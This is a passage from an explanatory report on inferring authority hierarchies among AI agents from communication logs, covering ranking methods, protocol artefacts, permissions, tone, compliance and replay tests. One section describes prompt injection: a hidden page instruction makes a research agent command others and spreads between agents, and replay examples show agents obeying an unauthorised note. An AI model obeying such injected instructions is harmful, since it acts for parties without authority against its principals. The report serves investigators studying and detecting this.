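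The workers had the same prompts in both forms, so their prompts didn't reveal the hierarchical Manager's power, just as the London prompts didn't reveal the coordinator. The important difference is that Agachan and colleagues' software carried out the Manager's decision. When the Manager rejected a report, the software returned it to the Writer, which had to take another turn. This suggests that investigators should pay more attention to what an agent can make the software do than to its title.

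### Elected leaders in a fishing community

Leaders can also hold a publicly known office without being able to enforce their decisions. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues created such leaders in AgentElect, a simulation described in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). A group of agents shares a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then multiply. The simulation lasts six months but ends early if the agents catch so much that the stock collapses.

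In the main version with elections, the group has four candidates and four voters. Each month the candidates propose fishing policies and the voters choose one. The winning candidate becomes leader, sees how much everybody caught, writes a report and opens the group's discussion. All the agents know who the leader is and which policy won, but the simulation doesn't force anyone to follow it.

The candidates have different personalities. Altruistic candidates put the group's catch ahead of their own, prosocial ones care about both, individualistic ones care only about their own, and competitive ones also want others to do badly. Voters strongly preferred the altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

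Across the experiments, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total and lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. An investigator needs to know whether the leaders also stood out in the group's conversation.

#### Candidates' places in the network

Faulkner and colleagues built a network from the discussions by drawing an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first mentioned the second by name or nominated it to speak next. An agent can mention another without writing to it, so the network isn't a communication graph. For example, a competitive candidate would look more central if several voters complained about its huge catch.

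In groups with one candidate of each of the four types, prosocial candidates scored 82.60 on degree centrality, the total number of mentions and nominations an agent received, and competitive candidates scored 63.40. The difference wasn't statistically significant. There was also no significant difference in betweenness.

Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the group drew on losing candidates about as much as on winning ones, but their test can't establish this. The prosocial candidates' score was 30% higher, and with ten runs per setting, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

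One measure, importance centrality, which works much like PageRank, did separate the types. In groups with one prosocial, two individualistic and one competitive candidate, the individualists scored significantly higher on it than the prosocial candidate, although the prosocial candidate generally won the largest share of the vote. Ranking candidates by this measure would therefore have put the usual winner below the individualists.

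#### Leaders and followers

These tests compare candidates' personalities, not leaders with followers. All four candidates drafted policies and competed for votes, whether or not they won, and the network combines discussions from the whole simulation even though the leader could change every month. To learn whether leaders communicate differently from other agents, researchers would need to compare each month's leader with everyone else in that month's discussion.

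Such a comparison might find a difference. Faulkner and colleagues include a drawing of one network in which the candidates, especially the altruistic and prosocial ones, have strong links to many other agents, but they didn't test whether those links were stronger than the voters'. The leader also opened every discussion, so the order of speakers could identify the leader even if the number of mentions didn't. But that would work only because the simulation has a fixed procedure, which an investigator would have to know about first.

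The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models may respond differently to an elected leader, so these results are weak evidence of how visible leaders would be in a current team's logs.

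## Why AI agents' messages can point to the wrong superior

Ranking methods infer a difference in rank from a difference in traffic between two parties. Among AI agents, traffic also depends on the communication protocol, the software that carries the messages, how long the work takes and people who don't appear in the log. In the experiments with coding teams, for example, the agents that knew the least sent the most messages. An investigator can look for signs of most of these problems, but not all of them.

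### Every request gets a reply

Much agent software works by request and reply. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. According to its *Overview* (2026), the server answers each client request with a result or an error and must not make requests of its own. An orchestrator that reaches its subagents this way gets one reply per request, unless someone turns on optional notices.

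If a log contains only such pairs, net flow, SpringRank and agony all fail to produce a ranking. To prove this, let Rᵢⱼ be the number of requests from i to j. Party i sends j those requests, plus one reply to each request from j, so

Wᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ + Rⱼᵢ = Wⱼᵢ.

The two agents in each pair therefore send each other the same number of messages, no matter which one makes the requests. Each agent receives as many messages as it sends, so every net flow is 0.

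SpringRank's equations have net flow on the right-hand side, so they become

Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ + Wⱼᵢ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) = 0.

If a party has the highest rank in a connected group, none of its differences sᵢ − sⱼ can be negative. Their weighted sum is zero, so all its contacts must have the same rank as it does. The same reasoning applies to those contacts, then to their contacts, until everyone in the group has the same rank. De Bacco and colleagues' optional correction, which pulls ranks towards zero, doesn't help because it sets every rank to 0.

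For agony, each request and its reply form a loop of two messages. A loop of k messages always costs at least k, so a log of m messages costs at least m under any ranking. Putting everyone on one level costs exactly m, which makes m the minimum and gives a hierarchy score of

h = 1 − m/m = 0.

A program may still output levels. Any ranking that places agents who contact each other at most one level apart also has a total penalty of m, so the program could place a subagent above its orchestrator without increasing the penalty. An investigator should check the hierarchy score before drawing conclusions from the levels.

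The three methods can fail even when the traffic within each pair goes only one way. Suppose an orchestrator sends a task to A, A sends a draft to B, and B sends a report to the orchestrator. Each party sends one message and receives one. *Faster way to agony* uses the fact that such a balanced network splits into loops that share no messages. The minimum agony therefore equals the number of messages again, and the hierarchy score is 0. Net flow is 0 for everyone, and the earlier SpringRank argument still applies because the right-hand side of its equations depends only on each party's totals.

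If every agent's sent and received totals are nearly equal, replies are probably being counted as separate messages. Folding each reply into its request fixes this, but the resulting graph shows who started each exchange, which can depend on the protocol's version. Suppose a tool has to ask "Delete 3 files?" before it can finish a job. Under the older rules, the server sent this question as its own request, so the folded graph had one arrow in each direction. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a procedure, introduced in July 2026, in which the server returns the question as a result and the client repeats its original request with the answer attached. The folded graph then has two arrows from the client and none from the server. The update moves the client's asymmetry from 0 to 1, although the same party still decides whether to delete the files.

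### The protocol determines who seems senior

One-way messages break the balance, but they can do so in either direction. Suppose an orchestrator sends a worker 10 requests and gets 10 replies. As in the office example, each message counts as a vote that its recipient ranks higher. With two parties, the SpringRank gap is the difference in messages received divided by the total number of messages.

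| Extra messages | Orchestrator sends | Worker sends | Orchestrator's rank minus worker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 unanswered progress notices from the worker | 10 | 40 | (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6 |
| 30 unanswered status polls from the orchestrator | 40 | 10 | (10 − 40)/50 = −0.6 |

The orchestrator has the same authority over the worker in all three rows. Counting each message as evidence that the sender is the superior would swap the two signs, but the results would still contradict each other.

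Progress notices of this kind are a normal part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Progress* (2025) explains that a party that wants updates on a request includes a token in it, and that the recipient of a notice must not respond. The orchestrator's settings therefore influence how often the worker seems to write to its superior. Unanswered polls could appear in a log if the worker posts its status in a shared file, or if the logging software drops automatic replies.

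Statistical tests don't catch this error. With SpringRank's β at 1, the gap between two parties who exchange 50 messages has a standard deviation of √(1/50), or about 0.14. Gaps of 0.6 and −0.6 are both more than four standard deviations from zero, so either would look like strong evidence. But the calculation counts the 30 notices separately, even though they all result from one setting.

The same thing happens with Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to delegate tasks to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes three ways for the delegating agent to follow a task: it can poll for the task's status, keep a connection open for a stream of updates, or have the other agent post updates to a web address. Suppose a task takes ten minutes and produces four updates. Polling every 30 seconds produces 20 polls and 20 answers, so the traffic is balanced. Streaming produces one request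 and four updates, so the delegating agent's asymmetry is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. Polling works behind a firewall that blocks all incoming connections, so a company's firewall rules could change which agent seems to be in charge.

An investigator can test for this by ranking the agents again without notices and polls. If the order changes, the original ranking mostly reflected the settings. Counting each task once, however many messages it generated, also stops a setting that produces many messages from dominating the result. In the example with 10 requests, either correction leaves the traffic balanced, so there is no ranking unless the investigator also folds the replies.

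### Routers and message brokers

A message broker is a program that receives messages and passes them on. Suppose an orchestrator sends four tasks to each of three subagents and gets four results from each, all through a broker. The log records 12 messages each way between the orchestrator and the broker, and 4 each way between the broker and each subagent.

The broker handles 48 messages, twice as many as the orchestrator, and every path between two agents runs through it. A maximum spanning tree therefore links each of the four agents only to the broker. A maximum arborescence does the same, and it doesn't identify who is at the top because it scores 24 with any of the five parties in that position.

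Such a program could deliver every message in a system without reading what the agents wrote. Since the July 2026 revision, MCP requests carry labels outside the message body that name the operation and the tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that gateways can use these labels to route a request without inspecting its body.

A relay usually repeats its incoming messages a moment later, so an investigator can spot it by comparing texts and times. The investigator can then replace the two arrows into and out of the relay with one arrow from the original sender to the final recipient. This is easiest if both copies of a message carry the same identifier. MCP's July 2026 revision standardised the names of the fields that hold such identifiers, so that engineers can follow a call from an application through several systems. Without identifiers, an investigator has to match messages by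 text, which becomes unreliable when the relay combines several messages into one.

Some relays do make decisions. In A2A, each agent publishes a list of its skills, and Ghumare notes that a routing agent reads these lists when deciding where to send work. That agent chooses who does a task even if it doesn't choose the task itself. Removing it from the graph would also remove that decision, so before removing a relay, an investigator should find out whether it followed a fixed rule or chose among several possible recipients.

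### Slow replies and hard work

In the email score from Rowe and colleagues, people rank higher if they get fast replies, because employees may answer important people first. An agent's reply time depends mostly on the task and on how the call is configured. By default, an A2A call returns only when the task has ended or the worker needs further input or authorisation, so the delay includes all the time the worker spends on the job. Ghumare contrasts a five-second answer with a twenty-minute research job. An orchestrator that assigns mostly research would seem less important than a junior agent that asks only for quick facts. If the developer changes one setting so that calls return immediately, most of this difference disappears.

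Very fast replies aren't a sign of deference either. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) studied Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents write posts and comment on each other's. Among posts that received comments, the median time to the first comment was 24 seconds, which Holtz attributes to automation, since the agents are always on.

Queues also delay replies. A worker that takes requests in order of arrival will keep the tenth requester waiting, even if that requester is its superior. The way a team's agents are connected adds delays too, as the timing study of four-agent teams showed.

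Delays in answering are little evidence of rank if they depend on the kind of task or the length of the answer and not on who asked. Where the log records when each run of the model started, an investigator can separate waiting time from working time and compare how long one worker left similar requests from different agents waiting. Even a consistent difference may only reflect a priority rule. For example, a monitoring agent's alerts might always go to the front of the queue even though that agent has no right to assign work.

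### Authority that leaves no message

A developer can give an agent authority in a system prompt, a configuration file or a permission setting, none of which adds a message to the log. Team membership can also be set without a message. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams of coding agents that exist only if somebody has switched the feature on. These agents share tasks as well as messages, so an agent that takes a task from a shared list could be following somebody's assignment without having received a message from them.

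*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents' settings allow them to do. It uses "authority" to mean the power a system gives someone to carry out an operation or make a binding decision. This differs from the right to instruct another agent, although a permission setting can affect both.

They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, they looked for the groups of people and agents who could bring it about together, counting only groups in which every member was necessary. They did this for 13 configurations of three coding tools: Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI.

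Each party p then gets a score between 0 and 1:

a(p) = (1/599) × Σₓ 1/d(p, x).

Here d(p, x) is the size of the smallest such group that includes p and can bring about outcome x. An outcome adds 1 if p can bring it about alone, ½ if p needs one other party, and nothing if p can't contribute. When Codex must ask for approval, its main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 together with the user, so its score is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. With full access, the main agent needs no approval and scores 1.

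The agents that a main agent starts can have exactly the same score as it does.

| Configuration | Main agent | Agents it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 0.896 | 0.896 for all four types |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 0.527 | Generalist 0.527, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0.000 |

A Codex agent that starts a subagent is the subagent's superior in the authority graph because it assigned the work. But the subagent inherits the agent's permissions, so it can make the same changes to the user's files. A ranking based on message traffic can at best show who assigned the work, not whether the subagent could have acted without its superior.

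The names of agents and configurations are also unreliable guides to what they can do. OpenCode's Explore subagent is meant for searching code, yet it could bring about all 537 outcomes that the main agent could. OpenCode's Plan configuration stops the main agent from using the ordinary file-editing tool, but Chen and colleagues found that it allowed the same 537 outcomes as the Build configuration. The agent could still run commands or delegate the work.

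Some settings leave indirect signs. When Codex has to ask for approval, an attempt at one of those 279 outcomes should produce an approval request. But if a log has no such requests, the agent may have had full access, or it may have needed approval for some actions and never attempted them. An investigator needs the settings and software version that applied during the run, and may have to test a copy of the system to see what they allowed.

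These scores apply only to particular versions of the three tools, and discovering another way to reach an outcome could change them. They count a reviewer as a separate participant regardless of how carefully it checks. They also can't show whether an agent was entitled to do what it was able to do.

### Principals outside the log

A network built from agents' replies can leave out the people they work for. Moltbook's reply network, for example, has a node for each agent but none for its owner, because only the agents post. Yet Holtz found the phrase "my human" in about 9.4% of messages from the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 active agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments.

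Communication between the agents was mostly one-way. Holtz found that 19.7% of the links from one agent to another were reciprocated, compared with cited figures of 30% to 70% for some human social networks. Of the comments agents posted, 93.5% received no replies.

When some agents receive far more comments than they write, ranking methods have plenty of data, but they would mostly rank agents by popularity. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that an account called Senator_Tommy received comments from 288 agents and commented on posts by only 12. Treating recipients as senior would put it near the top of the network. But attracting comments doesn't give an agent the right to instruct the commenters, and each of them may answer to a different person.

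Price and colleagues also show how much reciprocity depends on what counts as a link. They found reciprocity of about 1% over twelve days, but their data included only direct comments on posts, whereas Holtz's also included replies to other comments. This difference probably explains much of the gap, although the two studies also covered different periods and had different limits on the number of comments collected per post.

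*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) describes Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI because people set the agents' prompts and objectives. Suppose one person owns two agents and tells the first to comment on everything the second writes. The log would show a steady flow of comments from the first agent to the second, but neither agent directs the other, and the person who directs both would not appear in the log.

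An investigator can look for agents that start new work without any incoming message, mentions of someone who never appears as a sender, and identical text from many accounts. On Moltbook, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages. One operator with many accounts could have produced these duplicates, but so could agents copying each other. Price and colleagues point out that public traces aren't enough to tell whether a human prompted an agent or the agent acted on its own, and weak account checks meant that some "agents" may have been people.

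If the agents' owners are known, the graph should include them and show which agents share an owner. If they aren't, a placeholder above each agent shows that its owner is unknown. This keeps readers from assuming that the highest-ranked agent is at the top of the whole hierarchy, though it doesn't recover any missing instructions.

### Instructions from someone with no authority

An agent may follow instructions from a party that has no right to give them. Security researchers call this prompt injection when someone plants the instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or document.

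Suppose a research agent reads a page with a hidden instruction to gather everyone's results. It tells four other agents to report to it, and each sends it five reports. The research agent has now received 20 messages and sent 4, so its net flow (messages received minus messages sent) is +16, the highest in the team. A method that treats the agent with the highest net flow as the superior would wrongly pick the research agent. Reading the messages could lead to the same mistake, because the research agent gave an order and the others obeyed.

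When an agent follows instructions injected through a page, the page's author never appears in the log as a sender. Chen and colleagues cite several studies of how injected instructions spread from agent to agent, so an agent can act on instructions from a page it never opened. An investigator who traces the behaviour back one step will find only another agent that passed the instructions on.

If an agent's requests to other agents change suddenly just after it reads something from outside, an investigator has good reason to suspect injection. This pattern is easier to see when the graph includes documents and tool results as nodes. The investigator can also check whether the new requests repeat wording from those sources, but a text search can miss the connection because agents often rephrase what they read.

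Finding the source document shows that it influenced the agent, but doesn't establish whether it had authority. A principal might have delegated authority to the document by telling the agent to follow its steps.

### Roles that change during a run

SpringRank uses all the messages in a log together, so it can misrank agents that swap roles. Suppose an orchestrator sends B 12 one-way orders in the morning and then hands over coordination, and B sends the orchestrator 12 orders in the afternoon. Over the whole day, the two agents appear equal. If B sends only 6 orders, counting each order as a vote for its sender puts the orchestrator (12 − 6)/18 = 0.33 above B, even though B was in charge when the day ended.

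Ranking the agents separately before and after the handover would give the right answer for each period. That is easy if the log records the handover. If it doesn't, an investigator might try many possible handover times and keep the one that gives the clearest reversal in the ranking, but in a short log some split will usually look convincing by chance.

De Bacco and colleagues also mention methods from sport that update ranks after every match, such as the Elo system used in chess. Applied to messages, Elo would raise one party's rank and lower the other's after each message, by more when the message's direction was unexpected. Such methods can follow a change of leader even when the handover time is unknown. But they also react quickly to a burst of progress notices, so an investigator should remove those first.

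A role may also outlast the agent that holds it. In Chen and colleagues' framework, agents can start and finish while the system's configuration stays the same, so an investigator needs to know which agent held a role at a given moment. This became harder to establish from MCP traffic alone when the protocol's July 2026 revision removed the session identifiers that tied a client's requests together. Clients should still name themselves in each request, but the example in the protocol's announcement gives only an application's name and version, which several agents could share. A server can issue an identifier for a piece of work, such as a shopping basket, and expect it back in later requests. This helps an investigator follow the work, but the identifier no longer shows who is acting if one agent passes it to another.

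### When message traffic does follow authority

The assumption behind the ranking methods holds when roles are fixed, assignments go one way and the log is complete. Suppose an orchestrator assigns work to two team leads, each lead assigns work to three subagents, and no agent changes role. All instructions go through the logged messages, and the agents put their results in a shared folder, which the graph leaves out. Every arrow in the graph is then an assignment.

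SpringRank places each party exactly one unit above those it assigns work to if each assignment counts as a vote for its sender. Agony gives the correct three levels with no penalty if the arrows are reversed. Neither result depends on how many assignments each agent sends, so a team lead that sends many doesn't rank above the orchestrator.

An investigator still has to establish that the arrows are assignments, because a line of agents that each pass a draft to the next also gets a perfect hierarchy score. An investigator who can read every message and pick out the assignments can draw most of the chart without a ranking method. Ranking is therefore most useful when the text of only some messages survives. If those messages show that the system's traffic consists of one-way assignments, the investigator can reasonably rank the remaining agents by their message counts.

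## Checking a proposed hierarchy against orders, compliance and repeated runs

A ranking based on message counts is only a guess about who directs whom. An investigator can check it by reading the messages, seeing which orders agents carried out, rerunning an agent with a message removed, and testing whether the result could be due to chance and whether it recurs in repeated runs. The later checks generally take more work, since reading requires only the log while rerunning agents requires a working copy of the system.

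### Orders, requests, reports and approvals

The first step is to sort the messages by purpose. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Example | Usual direction in a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "Delete the March backup." | Superior to subordinate |
| Request for information | "Which backup is newest?" | Either |
| Report | "All 40 tests passed." | Subordinate to superior |
| Approval | "Approved. Publish it." | Superior to subordinate |

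In the log about the missing file, sorting the messages by type separates agents that had tied on message counts. The orchestrator gave four orders, and all three subagents sent it reports. The reviewer's message about ledger.db is harder to classify, because it may have been an order or just an opinion.

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) sorts agents' messages into ten categories. It separates requests for information from directives, which ask for further action, such as "Wait before querying!" The agents were peers, so even a blunt order doesn't show that the sender had a right to give it.

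*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes its categories from speech act theory, the study of what people do by saying things. One is the declaration, such as an approval, which changes an institutional state. Declarations are especially useful for checking a hierarchy because they usually work only if the sender has the right standing. If the software held back a release until the reviewer wrote "Approved", the developer had probably given the reviewer that decision. If the software would have published the release anyway, the reviewer was only giving an opinion.

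A language model can sort the messages if the log is too long to read. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label each part of a message as a question, disagreement, suggestion or acknowledgment, with more than one label allowed. The instructions required a question to genuinely seek information and not be a disguised order. Labels from Kimi K2.6, a model from a different family, mostly matched GPT-4o-mini's.

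Two models can still make the same mistake, so an investigator should also label a sample by hand. Human and model labellers shouldn't see the senders' names. A labeller who expects the orchestrator to be in charge may read the orchestrator's suggestions as orders, and the check would then confirm the ranking even if it were wrong.

### What tone reveals about rank

Tone seems like another clue to rank, because people may write differently to a boss. Eric Gilbert, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, searched the Enron emails for phrases that predict whether the recipient outranks the sender. The best predictors of an email to a superior included "the ability to", "thought you would" and "kitchen", according to *Email Language Tips Off Work Hierarchy* (Georgia Tech, 2012). Phrases that predicted the recipient was not a superior included "have you been" and "you gave". Gilbert removed phrases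 that seemed specific to Enron and left out emails sent after 1 May 2001, when the company's crisis was approaching.

Some of these phrases are plausible signs of rank. In NPR's *Researcher Decodes Workplace Rank From Emails*, Gilbert explained "thought you would" as hedging, which avoids committing the writer to a view, and "have you been" as a superior checking on someone's progress. It's harder to see why "kitchen" would predict rank anywhere else.

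The phrases also don't distinguish emails to subordinates from emails to peers. Agarwal and colleagues explain that Gilbert compared emails where all the recipients outranked the sender with emails where none did, so the second group includes emails between equals. An email full of "downward" phrases could therefore be from one manager to another.

Agarwal and colleagues used Gilbert's phrases to predict which of two people was senior, in about 2,600 pairs who had emailed each other. Predictions from the phrases were right for 82.4% of pairs, compared with 87.6% for choosing the person with more email contacts. Wording also can't help with pairs who never write to each other, which was most of the pairs in their data. A method that got every emailing pair right and guessed the rest at random would have been right for only 59.6% of all 13,724 pairs.

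#### Deference between equals

*Appeasing Equals* (Fragale, Sumanth and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people are most deferential to their superiors, using 322 emails that 21 employees of an Enron trading division sent to others in the division. Two coders counted hedges, such as "maybe", and disclaimers, such as "I hate to complain, but", and rated how agreeable, unassertive, polite and formal each email was. Everyone's rank, from 1 to 9, came from an organisation chart.

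The employees, both junior and senior, deferred more to people of similar rank than to people at the other level. A second study, of emails from management professionals at various organisations, also found the most deference between equals. Fragale and colleagues suggest that people of similar rank are each other's main rivals and their job titles don't settle who comes first, so they take more care not to seem to overstep.

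Together, the sender's and recipient's ranks explained only about 3% of the variation in deference. The recipient's rank alone had a correlation of 0.04 with deference, compared with 0.44 for the length of the email. An investigator who assumed that people defer only to those above them would often have mistaken colleagues for superiors.

#### Politeness in model output

Politeness is probably even weaker evidence of rank when a language model wrote the message. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models rely too much on politeness that minimises the imposition on the reader, even where people would prefer to build rapport. An orchestrator might therefore write "Could you possibly delete the old files?" to a subagent it has the authority to command. A developer can also tell every agent to be polite, which would remove much of the variation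 that an investigator hopes to use to infer rank.

Reading logs automatically adds further errors. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts who checked a model's judgements of politeness agreed with it about obvious signs such as "please" and "thank you", but found that it often overinterpreted hedges such as "maybe" and "could you". An investigator looking for deference would most want to count these hedges.

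### Which orders an agent carries out

An order is better evidence of direction if the recipient acts on it. Agent j's compliance with agent i is

c(i, j) = (orders from i that j carried out) / (orders from i that j could have carried out).

An order should count as carried out only if the log shows the matching action, such as a tool call that deletes the file. A reply of "Done" isn't enough. The investigator should also consider what the agent would have done without the order. If C runs the tests every hour anyway, it will appear to obey every order to run them.

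#### Proposals and final choices

Agents often make proposals that the recipient can follow in part. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely recipients followed such proposals in a simulated rural society of 18 agents. In each of 30 rounds, an agent could propose how up to three others should divide their labour among three resources. Every agent then made its own choice.

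Ji and colleagues scored each agent's "decision authority" by how closely its proposals to other agents matched what those agents chose in the same round. If one agent proposes that another put 60% of its labour into the first resource and 20% into each of the other two, a final choice of 60, 20 and 20 counts fully towards the proposer's score, and a choice of 10, 10 and 80 counts much less. An agent that makes no proposals to others scores zero.

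The number of agents an agent made proposals to strongly predicted its score, but the complexity of its public speeches did not. This is partly due to how the score is defined, since an agent that proposes nothing can't score above zero. The result still suggests that an investigator should count proposals and ignore how impressive an agent sounds.

A close match doesn't prove influence. The agents soon settled into specialised roles, so an agent could score well by recommending what the others were about to do anyway. No agent in the simulation had a formal right to direct another, so despite its name, the score measures influence at most.

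#### Agents that go along with anyone

High compliance would point to a superior if agents obeyed superiors much more often than other parties. YS (2026) found little sign of such a difference in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*. In each experiment, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of them a private belief that the policy was wrong. The 100 scenarios covered five levels of backing for the policy, from casual mentions by a few people to a mandate from a chief executive or government.

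YS counted an agent as conforming if its public statements were neutral or supportive. Averaged over eight models, conformity was between 80% and 88% at every level of backing, and highest at the weakest. The difference between levels was statistically significant when all runs were tested together (p = 0.005), but not for six of the eight models when each was tested separately. Conformity varied far more between models, from 64% to 94%.

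This experiment measured what agents said publicly, not whether they carried out orders, and the prompts told the dissenting agents to fit in. When YS removed both that instruction and a description of what the group seemed to think, conformity was still between 52% and 92%, depending on the model. An agent may therefore follow a casual remark as readily as a mandate, so compliance alone doesn't identify a superior.

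#### Why refusals are more informative

A refusal can reveal more than many acts of compliance. Suppose tests on similar systems show that agents carry out 95% of orders from a superior and 85% of orders from a peer. Each order that B carries out then multiplies the odds that the sender is its superior by

0.95 / 0.85 = 1.12.

Suppose B refuses 5% of orders from an agent that directs it and 15% of orders from other agents. If B obeys ten orders in a row from A, the odds that A directs B are multiplied by about 3. A single refusal multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.15, or one third, which roughly cancels the effect of all ten. This calculation treats each order as independent and assumes that B refused because of who sent the order, not because the order was harmful or impossible.

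*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) also suggests looking at refusals. It measured how often two models deferred to each other. When one copy of GPT-4.1-nano had the label "senior expert and team leader" and an identical copy had the label "junior trainee", their deference rates differed by 35 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the labels were equal.

When the two models differed in ability, giving the stronger one the senior label cut its deference from 75.7% to 37.1% but barely changed the deference of the weaker, junior model. When the weaker model had the senior label, both deferred about 75% of the time, so an investigator who saw only that pair's behaviour could not have told which was senior.

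#### Conflicting instructions

Conflicting orders are useful because an agent can't follow both. If the orchestrator tells agent B to keep a file and the reviewer tells B to delete it, B's choice shows which instruction it followed. An investigator can calculate the share of such conflicts that each sender wins.

An agent can follow an instruction for reasons unrelated to the sender's rank. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) examines which of up to five conflicting instructions a model carries out, and treats an instruction's position, its role in the chat and the label attached to it as separate possible causes. Suppose the orchestrator and the reviewer give B conflicting instructions 12 times. B follows the orchestrator in the 10 cases where the orchestrator wrote last, and the reviewer in the two where the reviewer wrote last. B may be following the latest instruction, as OpenAI's rules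 require when two instructions have equal authority. To separate the effect of rank from that of order, the investigator needs more conflicts in which the orchestrator wrote first.

How B handles conflicting instructions can also reveal more than which one it finally follows. If B asks the orchestrator which to follow and then acts on the answer, B evidently treats the orchestrator as the agent that settles such conflicts.

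### Rerunning an agent without a message

The checks so far can't rule out that an agent would have acted the same way without the message. A replay tests this directly. The investigator restores the agent's input as it stood before the action, removes or changes one message, and runs the model again. A model can respond differently to the same input, so each version needs many replays. The effect of a message is then

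effect = (share of replays with the action when the message is present) − (share when it is absent).

In an invented example, the developer has given the orchestrator the right to assign work to B. The orchestrator orders B to delete an old backup, and B does so. The investigator replays B's decision 20 times with the order and 20 times without it. In another 20 replays, the investigator replaces the order with an unsigned, unauthorised note in a shared file that contains the same instruction.

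| Message in B's input | Replays in which B deletes the backup | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's order | 18 of 20 | 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 |
| The unauthorised note | 14 of 20 | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 |
| Neither | 3 of 20 | |

Both messages influence B, but only the orchestrator has authority over it. The order's larger effect doesn't establish that authority. The gap of 0.20 between the two messages' effects has a standard error of about 0.12, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Even if thousands of replays confirmed the gap, it might come from the wording or position of the messages.

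#### Avoiding misleading replays

Removing an order may leave B with nothing to do, which makes almost any action less likely, so it is often better to replace the order with a neutral message of similar length. The investigator also has to remove copies of the order, such as a later message that quotes it or B's note to itself. The replay should use the same model version and settings, with the tools connected to a copy of the files so that B can't delete the originals.

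When two messages give the same order, removing them one at a time can hide their effect. Suppose the orchestrator and the reviewer both tell B to delete a file. B deletes it in 19 of 20 replays with both messages, 18 of 20 with either one alone, and 2 of 20 with neither. Removing just one message lowers the share of replays in which B deletes the file by 0.05, so each message appears not to matter. Removing both lowers it by 0.85, so together they account for most of the deletions.

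In the missing-file case, the investigator could keep A's list and the orchestrator's instruction to carry on, but remove the reviewer's message. If B still deletes ledger.db almost every time, the list and the instruction were enough. If B rarely deletes it, the reviewer's message probably made the difference. Neither result would show whether the reviewer had the right to send that message as an order.

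Replaying only B's decision also misses effects that pass through other agents. If the reviewer's message had first changed what the orchestrator wrote, the investigator would have to rerun the orchestrator as well as B. Rerunning a whole team takes more compute and adds more random variation, so it needs more repetitions.

#### Changing the apparent sender

An investigator can also keep a message's text the same and change its apparent sender. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether agents defer to a supposed authority against the evidence. Agents process medical cases in a five-stage sequence, and the third agent gives the same biased recommendation in every version. The versions differ only in whether the last two agents also receive a text that highlights the third agent's experience.

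The investigator could show B the same order as coming from the orchestrator in 20 replays and from the reviewer in another 20. If B obeys the orchestrator 18 times and the reviewer 6 times, it treats the two senders differently. This is probably the closest a replay can come to measuring authority, but it measures only the authority that B attributes to each sender. The developer may have given the reviewer the right to command B through a setting that B never saw. Equal obedience wouldn't prove equal authority either, because the strength of the backing mattered little in YS's experiments.

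#### Measuring sensitivity from the inside

An investigator with access to an agent's policy, the mathematical function that turns its observations into actions, can measure influence without removing anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* for three simulated agents that learned to push a box around obstacles. The agents were small neural networks, not language models.

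They calculated the gradient of each agent's action with respect to every other agent's state, such as its position and speed. This is how much the action changes when the state changes very slightly. If |∇ⱼᵢ| is the sensitivity of agent j's action to agent i's state, agent i's score is

Dᵢ = Σⱼ (|∇ⱼᵢ| − |∇ᵢⱼ|).

An agent scores highly if others respond strongly to it and it responds weakly to them. For example, if the other two agents have sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.6 to agent 1, and agent 1 has sensitivities of 0.3 and 0.1 to them, its score is (0.8 + 0.6) − (0.3 + 0.1) = 1.0. The highest scorer counts as the leader.

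The leader could change as the task moved from pushing in a straight line to avoiding an obstacle. Different starting values for the networks also produced different hierarchies, some with one lasting leader and others with several agents taking turns. An investigator who measured the team at only one moment could miss a change of leader.

The word "leader" may also be misleading. The agents lost points for colliding, so an agent could score highly as a leader because the others had to steer around it. And the method doesn't transfer easily to language models that exchange text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. An investigator would have to work with the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which many commercial providers don't make available.

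### Chance, repetition and known hierarchies

Even random traffic will produce some kind of ranking. To find out whether the real log is more hierarchical than chance would make it, an investigator can shuffle the log many times and compute the same score for each shuffled version. If b of N shuffled logs score at least as high as the real one, the probability of such a score by chance is about

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1).

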